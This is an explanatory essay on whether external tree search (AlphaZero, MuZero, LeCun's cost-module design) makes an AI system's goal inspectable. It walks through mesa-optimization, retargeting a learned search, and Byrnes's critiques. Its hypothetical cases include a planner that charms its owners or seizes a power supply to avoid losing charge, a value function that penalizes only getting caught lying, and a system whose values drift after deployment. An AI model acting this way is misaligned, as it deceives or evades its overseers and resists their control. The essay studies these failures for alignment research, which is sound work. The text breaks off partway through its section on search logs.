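# Does external tree search make an AI system's goal inspectable when its evaluators are learned?

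## How tree search works and where its judgements come from

Tree search is a way for a computer program to choose an action by working through possible futures. The program lists the actions available in the present situation, works out where each one leads, and repeats the process from there, building a branching diagram called a tree. It then compares the branches and takes the first step of a good one.

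Tree search needs scores to compare moves. In noughts and crosses, a program can follow every branch to the end and apply the rules to determine who won. Chess has far too many branches for that, so part of the program has to score unfinished positions. Programmers used to write that part by hand, but in many current systems it is a neural network, a large set of numerical weights adjusted during training until the outputs fit the data. Nobody chose the individual weights, and it is hard to work out from them which features of a position raise its score.

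This matters to people who want to check an AI system's goal before they rely on it. If the search runs as ordinary program code outside the network (external tree search), an engineer can log every future the program considered and the score each one received. But trained networks still produce those scores in AlphaZero and MuZero, two game-playing systems from DeepMind, and in many systems that search over text written by a language model. So it is unclear whether moving the search outside the network also moves the goal outside, or only the procedure that optimizes for it.

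### One simulation, step by step

The most widely used method of this kind is Monte Carlo tree search. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Rémi Coulom's work on computer Go. The method repeats a cycle of four steps, often hundreds of times for a single decision.

Suppose a chess program is using tree search to find a move for White. The current position is the root of the tree. In the first step, selection, the program follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a leaf, a position it has not yet examined. In the second step, expansion, it adds the moves available at the leaf to the tree so that later searches can go further. In the third step, evaluation, it gives the leaf a number, which is higher the better the position looks. In the fourth step, backup, it returns along the same path, adds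 one to each move's visit count, and averages the new number into each move's score.

That is one simulation. AlphaZero ran 800 per move during training, which took about 40 milliseconds in chess. In a match, it then plays the move at the root with the most visits.

The evaluation step has changed a great deal since the method began. The review *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) describes the classic version, in which the program plays the rest of the game with random moves and uses the result as the leaf's score. This score is crude, since random players blunder constantly, but it involves no trained component, so every number in the tree can be traced to the rules of the game.

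AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), replaces the random games with a single neural network. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each possible move and a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end. The move probabilities, called the policy prior, steer the search towards some branches and away from others. The part of the network that produces v is called the value network, and AlphaZero assigns v to the leaf.

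### The selection rule

On the way down the tree, AlphaZero needs a rule for choosing among the moves at each position. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, set it out in a later DeepMind paper on chess. At position s, the program follows the move a with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average leaf score from earlier simulations that passed through this move, so it measures how well the move has done so far. P(s,a) is the policy prior, the probability that the network gave the move before any search. N(s) counts the visits to the position, and N(s,a) counts how many of those visits tried this move. The number c sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

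The second term is a bonus for moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move, because N(s,a) is in the denominator, and grows slowly as the search tries other moves.

For example, suppose c is 1.25 and the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has an average score of 0.30, a prior of 0.50 and 60 visits, so its total is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. Move B has an average score of 0.10, a prior of 0.10 and 3 visits, so its total is 0.10 + 0.31 = 0.41. The search therefore tries B, even though its average and prior are lower. If the new leaf under B scores −0.20, B's average drops to 0.025 and its bonus shrinks. Its total falls to about 0.28, so the search goes back to A.

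Zahavy and colleagues give a formula in which c is not strictly constant but grows slowly with the number of visits. With the constants that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) report for MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, c rises only from 1.25 to about 1.29 after 800 visits.

An older rule, which Wei and colleagues give for language-model search, has no P, so its bonus depends only on the visit counts. AlphaZero's rule uses the network's output twice, in the prior P and in the leaf scores that make up Q. The counts, the square root and c are bookkeeping that anyone can read in the code.

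Search makes AlphaZero much stronger than its network alone. Zahavy and colleagues note that AlphaZero is about 1,000 Elo points weaker when it plays straight from its policy prior, a gap at which the stronger side wins nearly every game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) explains that search can reveal a strong reply to an attractive move, or a less obvious move that leads to a better position. The search also depends on the network. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the hand-tuned program it defeated. AlphaZero could examine so few because the network guided its search.

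### Three things that could be AlphaZero's goal

AlphaZero's objective in chess comes from the rules of the game, and a person can state it in a sentence: a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. This written objective appears in the code, and AlphaZero applies it to every finished game.

The value network's output, v, predicts that result. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference (z − v)² between v and z, the actual outcome of a game AlphaZero has played against itself. The prediction can differ from the written objective in two ways. It can be wrong, most obviously in positions unlike those in the training games. Even an accurate v describes how games tend to end when AlphaZero plays both sides, which is not the same as how they would end between perfect players.

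The search maximizes a third thing, the effective objective, which is the set of scores in the tree when the program picks its move. In AlphaZero these scores come from a mixture of the rules and the network. When a simulation reaches checkmate or a draw inside the tree, the program ignores the network and uses the score that the rules provide, which is rule-grounded evaluation. Everywhere else it uses v. The 2021 review describes reaching a finished game during expansion as "extremely rare", at least for problems in general, so the mixture must be almost entirely v early in a chess game. The rules' share grows near the end of a game. Suppose a move has 100 visits, 5 of which ended in a forced win worth +1, and the network scored the other 95 leaves at an average of 0.20. The move's average is then 0.24, of which the network supplied 0.19.

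The policy prior complicates this a little, because AlphaZero plays the most visited move and the prior influences which moves the search visits. The average evaluations dominate when the search runs many simulations. When it runs few, the visit counts stay close to the prior, so the final choice depends substantially on a component that doesn't score outcomes.

Zahavy and colleagues changed the effective objective of a tree search while keeping the search procedure the same. They wanted a team of chess players with different styles, so they rewarded most of the players both for winning and for reaching positions unlike their teammates'. Inside the tree search they altered only the value estimate, which became a weighted sum of the usual prediction and a second, learned prediction of the novelty reward, together with the novelty rewards collected along the path. The selection rule and the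 visit counts worked as before. The resulting players castled on different sides and built different pawn structures. We can't attribute all of these differences to the altered value estimates, because training had also changed each player's policy prior.

### Which parts other systems learn

AlphaZero's tree search relies heavily on the written rules of the game. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, it uses them to compute the next position, exclude illegal moves and recognize the end of the game. MuZero uses a learned model for all three tasks and still matched AlphaZero's strength at chess, shogi and Go.

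MuZero first encodes the board or video-game screen as a list of numbers. A latent dynamics model takes that list and a proposed action, then predicts a reward and a new list representing the next state. The numbers have no assigned meaning, and Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the internal state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it". The program checks move legality only at the root. Deeper in the tree, the search can continue past checkmate, where the network still supplies the value. The true result of the game is used to train the network's weights, but the search doesn't use it.

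Language-model search works on text. Wei and colleagues divide such systems into a search mechanism, a reward formulation and a transition function. For a mathematics problem, the state is the solution so far, and the language model writes several candidate next steps, each of which becomes a branch. There is no opponent, and the program searches for the line of reasoning that scores highest on a function V. V can range from a hand-written heuristic to a learned reward model, which is a network trained to score outputs or reasoning steps.

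Those scores can be given for the finished result alone or for each step along the way. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) distinguishes these as outcome rewards and process rewards, and lists correct code and correct final answers as things an outcome reward can measure. A written check for correctness exists only where the task comes with one. A program can run tests on code, but a system facing a new mathematics problem usually has no answer sheet, so the final score has to come from somewhere else, often another network.

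The last family differs most from chess. It includes LeWorldModel, which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built for simulated control tasks such as pushing a block into place. (One of the group is Yann LeCun, who proposed the general design that it follows.) An encoder network turns a camera image into a vector of 192 numbers, and a predictor network estimates how an action will change that vector. Training involves no rewards and no tasks. To set a task, a user supplies an image of the desired result. The planner encodes that image too, and looks for actions whose predicted final vector has the smallest squared distance to it:

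cost = ‖predicted final vector − goal vector‖²

This planner uses the cross-entropy method, which draws whole action sequences at random, keeps the best few, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a study of a planner of this type, gives a typical configuration of 30 rounds with 300 candidate sequences each, of which the best 30 guide the next draw. The planner therefore imagines 9,000 futures to make one plan. It doesn't build a tree in the strict sense, but it belongs in the comparison because ordinary code still generates futures and ranks them by a score.

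The distance formula fits on one line, and *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out that it alone decides the ranking in this kind of planning. But what the formula rewards depends on the encoder, because the encoder determines which scenes lie close together. In the planner of *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), each image becomes 256 patches of 1,280 numbers each, so a single cost averages 327,680 squared differences, none of which has a label.

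| System | Transition rules | End-of-task score | Intermediate score | Proposal of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Written: the rules of the game | Written: win, draw or loss | Learned: value network | Learned prior over the moves that the written rules allow |
| MuZero | Learned: latent dynamics model | Learned inside the tree; the real result serves only as a training target | Learned: value and reward predictions | Learned prior; written legality check at the root only |
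| Language-model search | Written where a step simply extends the text; otherwise a tool or environment supplies the next state | Written where the task has a check, such as a passed test; otherwise usually learned | Written heuristic or learned reward model | Learned: the language model writes the candidate steps |
| Latent-distance planner (LeWorldModel) | Learned: predictor network | Written distance formula, applied in a learned space to an image that the user supplies | None: the cost applies only to the final predicted state | Written: random sampling, refined by the cross-entropy method |

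The intermediate score is the least likely to be fully written, and long tasks depend on it the most. The planner in the bottom row avoids an intermediate score, but only by using a learned encoder to judge the final state.

### Search inside the weights, and three grades of inspectability

Programmers write external tree search, but a neural network may also learn to search internally during training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through options for those that score high on an objective represented within it. If training produces a neural network that is itself an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and the objective it uses to choose its mesa-objective. Programmers do not specify the mesa-objective, so it can agree with the training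 objective on the training data and diverge from it elsewhere.

AlphaZero's tree search is an optimizer in this sense but not a mesa-optimizer, because people wrote it. A network that the search uses could still run a search of its own.

An objective can be "inspectable" in at least three senses. Suppose a bank lends to whoever has the highest credit score. The objective is located if an applicant knows which component holds it, in this case the score from one particular agency. It is queryable if the agency also runs a website where anyone can enter an income, a set of debts and a payment history and get a score back. It is readable if the agency publishes its points table, because the applicant can then say what the score rewards and work out what a very unusual borrower would get without having to ask.

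The website gives users scores without showing them the table behind those scores. Someone who enters ten thousand invented borrowers will get ten thousand scores and probably a decent guess at the pattern, but that guess may still be wrong for the next borrower, especially one unlike the others.

The rule that checkmate wins is readable. AlphaZero's value network is located, because the code shows exactly where the search calls it, and queryable, because one can give it any position and get v back. MuZero's value network is queryable too, but inside the tree its input is a vector whose meaning nobody has specified, so even a well-chosen query may be hard to interpret. External tree search plainly helps make an evaluator located and queryable. The dispute is over whether it can also make a learned evaluator readable and, if not, how much an overseer can do with an objective that is only located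 and queryable.

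## The case that explicit search puts the goal in view

The plainest statement of the optimistic view comes from a comment thread on *Seriously, what goes wrong with “reward the agent when it makes you smile”?*, an August 2022 post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher who writes as TurnTrout. TurnTrout imagines an agent controlled by a large neural network and a person who presses a reward button whenever the agent makes them smile, then asks what the agent would end up trying to do.

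TurnTrout expected training to produce a collection of small tendencies, each active in particular situations, such as telling a joke when a person is near. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, expected a general problem-solving routine with a few simple goals. He argued that training favours compact solutions, and that such a routine takes up less room than many special cases. He guessed that human values grow out of a few tens of simple drives. One participant agreed, but only for networks trained on a great many tasks, because a network trained only on smiles gains little from a general method. Others objected that running a search in every situation wastes computation, and that search is hard for a network to learn because a single pass through it contains no loops.

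One commenter doubted that current networks could learn such a routine and expected programmers to write the search by hand, using methods like Monte Carlo tree search, as they already had for MuZero. The commenter found this less frightening, because with a hard-coded search "we can see exactly where the mesaobjective is". Another participant hoped the commenter was right, since a hard-coded search would be very easy to point at a new goal and would mostly remove the problem of inner alignment, which is getting a trained system to pursue the objective its designers intended. But this participant added that somebody would have to rule out that the rest of the network was also searching "in more subtle ways".

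The commenter uses "mesaobjective" loosely, because people wrote this search and training didn't produce it, but the remark makes sense if it refers to the effective objective. An engineer who reads MuZero's code can point to every line where the search gets a value or a reward from the network. That is a gain over the agent discussed in the thread, whose participants couldn't agree whether there would be a few goals to find or hundreds of small tendencies.

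The claim is about where the objective is, and MuZero is a revealing example because every score inside its tree comes from a trained network. The condition in the reply also has some merit. AlphaZero's network can play chess with the search switched off, so it could have learned to look a few moves ahead on its own, and the code around it would look exactly the same.

### Pointing a search at a new goal

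Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, starts from the harder case of a network that has learned to search internally. The paper suggests setting that search's goal directly, a proposal now known as "retargeting the search".

A satellite navigation program accepts any address, so a driver who wants to go somewhere else can enter a new destination without changing the program. Wentworth hopes that a capable network contains something similar, a general search with a slot for the goal. The slot would be unlabelled, so an engineer would need tools for reading networks to find it. According to *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, the engineer would find the network's own concept of what people want, such as "what the user intends", then find the search process and rewire it to aim at that concept.

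This would work only if the network has a concept close to the human one. Wentworth expects this because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds studying the same world will tend to arrive at the same concepts. But *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that the network's version of the concept could be very fuzzy even if a weak form of the hypothesis is true.

The proposal also needs a search that will accept any goal. Wentworth argues in the smile thread that solving one problem means solving many smaller and quite different ones along the way, so a routine tied to a single goal would be no use on them. One objection is that efficient search depends on shortcuts, which may suit only the goal they were developed for. *Highlights*, a 2023 post that collects parts of the debate, includes his answer that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal.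 For example, a driver who knows which bridges flood in winter can use that knowledge on the way to any address.

Retargeting doesn't solve outer alignment, the problem of choosing a goal that people would be happy to see achieved. Interpretability tools that only partly work also don't help much with retargeting. An engineer who can tell that a network is representing a pathogen, but can't find its search process, has reason to worry but still can't retarget the search.

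Hard-coded search removes much of the difficulty of finding the search and its goal slot, because the programmer wrote both. Researchers have since tested retargeting on networks where they had to find these parts first, but in AlphaZero they could change the goal directly.

Suppose an engineer wants AlphaZero to play for draws. A quick edit to the code can make a draw score +1 and any other result −1, and the search will apply the new scores whenever it reaches a finished game. But the value function v learned to predict results under the old scoring, and it supplies almost every score in the opening, so the program would still play to win there.

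So AlphaZero's search code fits Wentworth's picture, but its shortcuts, the value network and the policy prior, do not. Both were trained on games in which each side was trying to win, so the engineer would have to retrain them and might then reasonably ask what the new value network had learned.

### LeCun's objective-driven design

A design whose learned parts contain no information about the goal would avoid that problem. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has proposed one. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he describes assistants that choose their actions by minimizing explicit cost functions, and says they should be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

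Suppose a kitchen robot of this type has to carry a pan of boiling water to the sink. A configurator sets up the other modules for the job. The perception module turns camera images into a representation of the current state, which in practice is a long list of numbers. The world model takes that state and an imagined action and predicts the next state. By repeating this, it predicts the sequence of states that would follow from a sequence of actions. The actor looks for the action sequence with the lowest cost. LeCun lists several ways to do this, including Monte Carlo tree search, other graph searches, and methods that follow the slope of the cost function downhill.

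The cost module computes what LeCun calls "discomfort" and has two parts. Designers build in the intrinsic cost, which is a little like pain or hunger in an animal, and training does not change it. The critic is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost. It can learn from a short-term memory of past states and their costs. The intrinsic cost corresponds to the rule in AlphaZero that checkmate wins, and the critic corresponds to the value network.

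For a particular job, LeCun describes the costs in another way. A task cost measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal. Guardrail costs apply to every predicted state along the way, and he calls them "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". If the planner simply adds them up, then

total cost = task cost(final state) + sum of guardrail costs(each state on the way)

One of the robot's plans takes the pan straight to the sink but passes it over a toddler's head, so it has a task cost of 0 and a guardrail cost of 9. Another goes round the table and sets the pan down slightly short of the sink, so it has a task cost of 2 and no guardrail cost. The robot chooses the second plan because its total cost is lower. It can make this choice without earlier training on toddlers and pans, as long as the world model predicts the scene correctly and the guardrail detects the danger.

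A guardrail can fail when it is only one term in a sum. If the detour had a task cost of 12, the planner would carry the pan over the toddler. To prevent this, the designer has to treat the guardrail as a limit that no plan may cross, or make the penalty so large that no task could outweigh it. A guardrail can also be outweighed when outcomes are uncertain. LeCun's world model can predict several possible outcomes for one plan, and he says the planner can use either the average or the worst case. A 1% chance of a guardrail cost of 9 adds only 0.09 to the average, so it would have little effect on a planner that uses averages.

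Longer tasks need several levels of planning. LeCun's example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level's objective is to reduce the distance to Paris, and it predicts that being at the airport would help. Being at the airport then becomes the objective for the level below, which plans to go down to the street and take a taxi. Guardrails apply at each level. A person sets only the top objective, and the system produces the lower ones while it runs, as predicted states in its learned representation.

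### Why LeCun calls it safe by design

LeCun's safety claim starts from what he thinks is wrong with language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of leading outside the set of correct answers, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer has about a 37% chance of being right, and a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance. LeCun concludes that such models are not controllable and that only a major redesign could fix them. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, so it applies poorly to a model that can notice a mistake and go back.

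Fine-tuning adjusts a network's weights on examples of good answers. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that developers can cover the common questions this way, but there will always be a long tail of prompts that nobody trained for, and the system may answer those with nonsense. He is talking about accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to safety. A model fine-tuned to refuse dangerous requests has learned from a finite set of them, whereas a guardrail cost applies to every plan the system considers, including plans for situations that no one anticipated.

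That is a good reason to prefer an explicit objective, and it explains why LeCun says in the 2024 lecture that guardrails can make these systems "safe by construction". He is more cautious elsewhere in the lecture, where he lists learning the cost modules and planning with an inaccurate world model among the unsolved problems. He proposes to solve alignment by trial and error, with tests in sandboxed systems. He compares designing objectives to making laws, which people already do for "human and superhuman entities". Legislators write laws in advance, but they often amend them after somebody finds a loophole. Designers who learn by trial and error will also need to change the guardrails, so the guardrails are presumably immutable only to the system itself.

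In the 2026 conversation, LeCun, by then executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, still argues that an intelligent machine needs one component to search for solutions and another to check whether a proposed solution is good. But he argues this on grounds of capability and doesn't mention guardrails. He says that people will remain the boss of AI systems and tell them what to work on.

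LeCun gives two examples of what the checking component does, which are testing whether something solves an equation and whether a route between cities is the shortest. A programmer can write down exactly what either check requires. He then says the search should happen in an abstract representation space, not in language. His interviewer, James Manyika, points out that this presupposes an objective function, which scientists who are exploring may not have. LeCun replies that a system can be curious, trying the actions whose outcomes it is least sure about. This is a sensible way to improve a world model, but it doesn't explain how to write a check on an abstract representation, which is a list of unlabelled numbers.

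### A known place, an editable goal and a goal that people understand

The optimistic view combines three claims, and the best supported is that the goal has a known location in the system. In AlphaZero, MuZero and LeCun's design, an engineer can tell from the code which components supply the scores, and so knows where to start looking. But there may be several such components, and the code can't show whether one of them also runs its own search.

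Whether people can edit the goal depends on what the other learned parts were trained to do. AlphaZero would have to be retrained to play for draws. LeWorldModel, the small planner that LeCun helped to develop, has networks that never learned a task, so a user can give it a new goal at once by swapping the goal image. This is the best case for the optimistic view, and it comes close to typing a new address into the navigation device. But it works only for goals that a picture can show. A picture can capture "get the pan to the sink" but not "don't frighten anyone on the way", because that applies to the whole journey and LeWorldModel's cost scores only the end of it.

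The architecture doesn't make the goal understandable. A cost function that checks an equation is readable because a person wrote it in terms that other people know. The robot's guardrail has to detect when a list of numbers describes a pan above a toddler, and the obvious way to build it is to train a network on examples of dangerous scenes. The designers could then freeze the network, making it immutable as LeCun wants, and test it on as many scenes as they liked. But freezing the weights wouldn't make them understandable, and it would also preserve any mistakes the network had learned.

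With LeCun's separate cost module, an overseer knows where to look and, in good cases, can change the task. His stronger claim, that the design is safe by construction, depends on someone knowing what the costs reward in untested situations. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes has challenged him on this part of the design.

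## The case that only the search moves out

The doubt about LeCun's claim predates Byrnes's reply to him. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues wrote two short passages on hard-coded optimization, their name for a search that programmers write and attach to a trained network. They thought it would make a hidden second search less likely and remove one cause of wrongly learned goals, but they did not think it would fix the goal.

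### What a written search takes out of the network

Hubinger and colleagues begin with why training might produce a search inside a network at all. Training can tune a network's responses to particular cases, or it can build a general search that works out each case as it arises. It has to spread the tuning over every case, whereas a search applies its full strength to the case at hand. They express this as

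help per case = (P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total training effort in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidate solutions. N is the number of cases that need different solutions, x is how much the network searches in each case, and f(x) is the training effort needed to build that search.

Suppose training can supply P = 10,000 bits of optimization, and a search that adds 20 bits to every case takes 4,000 of those bits to build. With 100 cases, tuning alone gives 100 bits per case and building the search gives 60 + 20 = 80, so tuning alone is better. With 1,000 cases, tuning alone gives 10 and building the search gives 6 + 20 = 26, so the search is better. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it shows why varied tasks such as chess favour search.

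A hand-written tree search lets a system search without learning how. In such a system, they say, the learned part supplies "only the objective function and not the optimization algorithm". The network then benefits less from learning to search, which partly answers the worry in the smile thread that it might also be searching. The answer is only partial because a value network that looked a few moves ahead would still predict better than one that didn't.

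So the written search does take some of the optimizing out of the network, but the objective is exactly what it leaves behind.

### The lamp and the button

The other passage, earlier in the paper, is about whether training can at least put the right objective there. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a training environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward depends only on the lamp. One agent tries to maximise button presses, and another tries to maximise lamplight. Both press the button constantly and earn the same reward, so a training process that scores agents on their behaviour can't distinguish them.

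The timing of the reward does tell them apart, because it comes ten seconds after each press and so must come from the lamp. Engineers can use this clue if they train a network to predict the reward and let a written search do the planning. A network that predicted a reward at the moment of each press would be ten seconds early every time, and training would correct it. Training pushes such a network to predict well "even if a bad prediction would result in a good policy". This is an advantage of separating the objective from the search, and AlphaZero and MuZero both have it, since DeepMind trained their value networks directly on the results of games.

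But according to the paper, a learned model of the objective will "still be underdetermined off-distribution", meaning that the training data fit several objectives that differ in situations the data don't cover.

We can extend the lamp example to this point. The network could predict every reward correctly by detecting that the lamp is lit, that somebody pressed the button ten seconds ago, or that there is a bright patch in the corner of the camera image where the lamp stands. In training, all three are true at the same moments.

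Suppose somebody removes the bulb. A search that uses the button-timing rule will keep pressing the button, because the network still predicts a reward. If there is a torch in the room, a search that uses the bright-patch rule may shine it at the corner. The search code and the location of the objective are the same in both cases. An engineer who thought to test the network with a dead bulb could rule out the button-timing rule, and could then add dead bulbs to the training data. That would resolve the question for bulbs, but not for differences that nobody had thought to test.

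### Byrnes on value functions

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *My AGI Threat Model*, makes a related argument about a complete agent, which he regards as a natural extension of systems like MuZero. The agent has three learned modules: a world model, a value function that estimates whether a predicted outcome would be desirable, and a planner that searches for plans the value function rates highly. Programmers also write a reward function, whose signals train the value function.

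Byrnes accepts that this agent has goals and that the value function holds them. He doubts that anyone can infer those goals from the reward function, because the two functions have "different type signatures", a programmer's term for the kinds of input and output a function has. The reward function takes whatever inputs the programmers connect to it, whereas the value function takes variables inside the world model, which are concepts the system has learned.

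Suppose a cleaning robot gets its reward from a dust sensor. The reward function receives only a sensor reading, so it can't score ideas such as "the guests arrive in an hour" or "there is tape over the sensor". The value function can score both if the robot's world model has learned the relevant concepts. Conversely, the sensor may respond to some pattern of dust for which the world model has no concept, and the planner can't aim for that pattern until the world model learns one.

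One reader objected that a value function isn't supposed to equal the reward function. It should predict the total reward still to come, so that

V(state) = reward now + expected V(next state)

If a child scores points for being high up, then at the top of a slide the child has a high reward but a low value, because the child is about to slide to the bottom. Reward and value can therefore differ even when nothing is wrong. Byrnes agreed and changed the post, which now compares the value function with the sum of the rewards.

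This weakens the point about inputs, but two of Byrnes's other reasons still hold. First, many value functions fit the same history of rewards. If programmers penalize a system each time they catch it lying, the record fits both a value function that gives lying a low score and one that gives a low score only to getting caught. Second, training has to credit each reward to a concept, and it can credit the wrong one. Byrnes compares this error to that of a woman who felt butterflies on a date and thought she had fallen in love, then found that she was coming down with flu.

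Byrnes also expects the value function to keep learning after deployment. If the system decides that a better microscope would be valuable and then realizes that it needs a smaller laser to build one, something has to assign a value to the laser. Not everyone agrees that this requires changing the weights, and AlphaZero's weights stay fixed during a match. But if the weights do change, an inspection describes the value function only as it was when inspected. Byrnes imagines a system that is helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, revises its picture of the world, and ends up valuing people no more than ants.

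### His reply to LeCun

LeCun's intrinsic cost, which training never changes, seems to avoid these problems, but Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that even a fully written cost can produce motives nobody wanted.

LeCun's paper suggests giving the system something like hunger. In a robot, this could be one line of code that raises the cost as the battery runs down, and anyone could read it. But if the world model predicts that people may decide not to recharge the robot, a planner that minimizes the cost will favour plans that remove this risk, such as charming its owners or getting control of a power supply. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals make the same means useful, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.

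The designers could delete the hunger term, but Byrnes doesn't think that would be enough. Curiosity, which the system may need to learn, raises the same difficulty, and so does a useful goal like designing a better solar cell. This objection applies to every planner with a readable objective, including one without neural networks. Someone who reads the battery rule knows exactly which outcomes have a low cost, but not how a capable planner will bring them about.

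LeCun also suggests social drives, such as one that lowers the cost when nearby people are happy. Nobody knows how to write a test for happiness in code. *Foom & Doom 2*, a later post by Byrnes, says more generally that reward functions "are written in code, not in natural language". LeCun's paper doesn't explain how to build the social drives, so Byrnes guesses that people would rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is in pain or is praising the robot. Engineers would then train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze its weights, and install it in the cost module.

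Freezing the network would preserve its mistakes, as with the kitchen robot's guardrail. In Byrnes's example, a room of people strapped to beds on permanent morphine drips keep thanking the machine for their treatment. The network might give this scene the highest scores for happiness, company and praise. The critic, which predicts future costs, could also be wrong, because it must extrapolate from past costs to untried plans. The planner searches for plans with unusually low costs, so it may seek out plans that either network misjudges.

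A commenter pointed out that the cost module probably receives the world model's variables rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that this might help the network handle new scenes but make the examples harder for people to label. If someone in the room were physically comfortable but distressed, the raters would have to know which of these facts the variables represented to decide whether the cost should be high or low.

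He also asked how an immutable cost could work if the world model keeps learning, which may be the most awkward question for LeCun's design. A frozen cost module could come to reward different things as the meaning of its inputs changes, just as a thermostat set to 20 would let the house get very cold if somebody switched its sensor from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Designers could prevent this by freezing the world model as well, but then the system could no longer learn about the world. They could instead retrain the cost module, but then it would no longer be immutable.

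Byrnes says that LeCun's design could lead to controllable AI if somebody solves the problem. He also says that people are sometimes kind, which is some evidence that a brain-like system can be kind too. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a response named after LeCun's hierarchical world model, suggests changes to the architecture that might meet Byrnes's objections. Byrnes and LeCun disagree partly about whether trial and error will be enough. Byrnes warns that engineers could reproduce a system's misbehavior whenever they liked and still not know how to correct it.

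### How much the separation is worth

People who share these doubts disagree about whether separate modules are easier to inspect than one large network. Both positions appear in the discussion of Ivan Vendrov's post *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*. Vendrov expects interpretability to become "much easier" with LeCun's design, because the system plans explicitly with a world model that only makes predictions. If engineers can understand the world model's hidden states, they can see what the system plans to do and stop any plan that involves a catastrophe.

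A commenter called Algon replied that the system is still "a big old pile of vectors". People can calculate with its cost function, but they may not understand what the cost means in terms of the network's own concepts. Those concepts may resemble human ones, but Algon says this is equally true of any current neural network. This is close to the strong version of the sceptical view, which holds that separating the modules makes the goal no easier to read.

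The moderate version is that engineers know where the goal is but can't yet read it, and are still better off than with a single undivided network. One participant in the thread wrote that interpretability seems "extraordinarily hard if not impossible" in this approach and would be even worse in others. Byrnes, who also holds the moderate view, allows in a comment under his reply to LeCun that the world model and the value function may each be a mess of a trillion uninterpretable numbers. He says it still matters that there are two of them and that engineers know where each one is, what it does and how training updates it, because this changes how they might intervene. Hubinger and colleagues also fit this view, since they think that training the objective directly avoids some failures.

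The moderate version is more convincing. If a single network turns camera images directly into motor commands, an engineer can show it a situation and see what it would do, but has no obvious way to find out how it rates an outcome. With a separate value function, the engineer knows where outcomes are scored and can compare the scores of two predicted outcomes before the robot moves, even though the function itself still isn't readable. Another reply to Algon points out that each action also has a causal explanation, because the system chose it after predicting a particular low-cost state. The engineer knows which state to decode, though decoding it may be hard.

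These advantages depend on each module doing only its own job. Vendrov himself says that if engineers train the modules together, the world model could begin to learn a policy of its own. Suppose a garden robot does badly whenever it crosses the flowerbeds. Joint training might lead the cost module to assign a high cost to crossing them, or it might lead the world model to predict, wrongly, that crossing them takes an hour. The robot would avoid the flowerbeds in either case, but in the second case someone who studied only the cost module would find nothing about them. The same doubt applies to MuZero, because DeepMind trained its dynamics model, value estimates and policy prior together.

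Byrnes has since made the same case against *The Era of Experience*, another proposal for building powerful AI with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he agrees that future systems may have more in common with MuZero than with language models. So he expects something like the architecture the optimists describe, and disputes only that people already know how to give it a good goal.

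### Questions that evidence could settle

Much of the disagreement between the two sides is testable. Vendrov's hopes depend on whether people can decode the hidden states of a world model, and on whether joint training leaves the goal in the module meant to hold it. The participants also disagreed about whether a module would develop its own search. One argued that there is little reason for training to add another optimizer to a system that already contains one, and another replied that optimizing would help every module do its job.

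The argument from underdetermination shows that a value network can have a perfect training record and still reward the wrong thing. It doesn't show how often this happens, or how often a search will reach the situations where it matters. If people can learn to predict a value network's mistakes before the search finds them, the optimists' case becomes much stronger. If they can't, designers may have to write more of the evaluator by hand, and how serious a drawback this is depends on how much worse the system then performs.

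## What a search log shows and what it leaves out

Both sides accept that engineers can record everything an external tree search does, but they disagree about how much of the system's goal the record contains. How much it contains depends mostly on how many of the scores in the tree come from the rules of the task, and on which situations the search visited.

### What goes into a log

A program can produce most of the log by saving its search tree to a file. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) save one tree for every decision. Each node holds a state, the actions available there, a visit count and an estimated value. The file also records how the nodes connect and what each action led to. A log of AlphaZero would also need the policy prior for each move, because the selection rule uses it.

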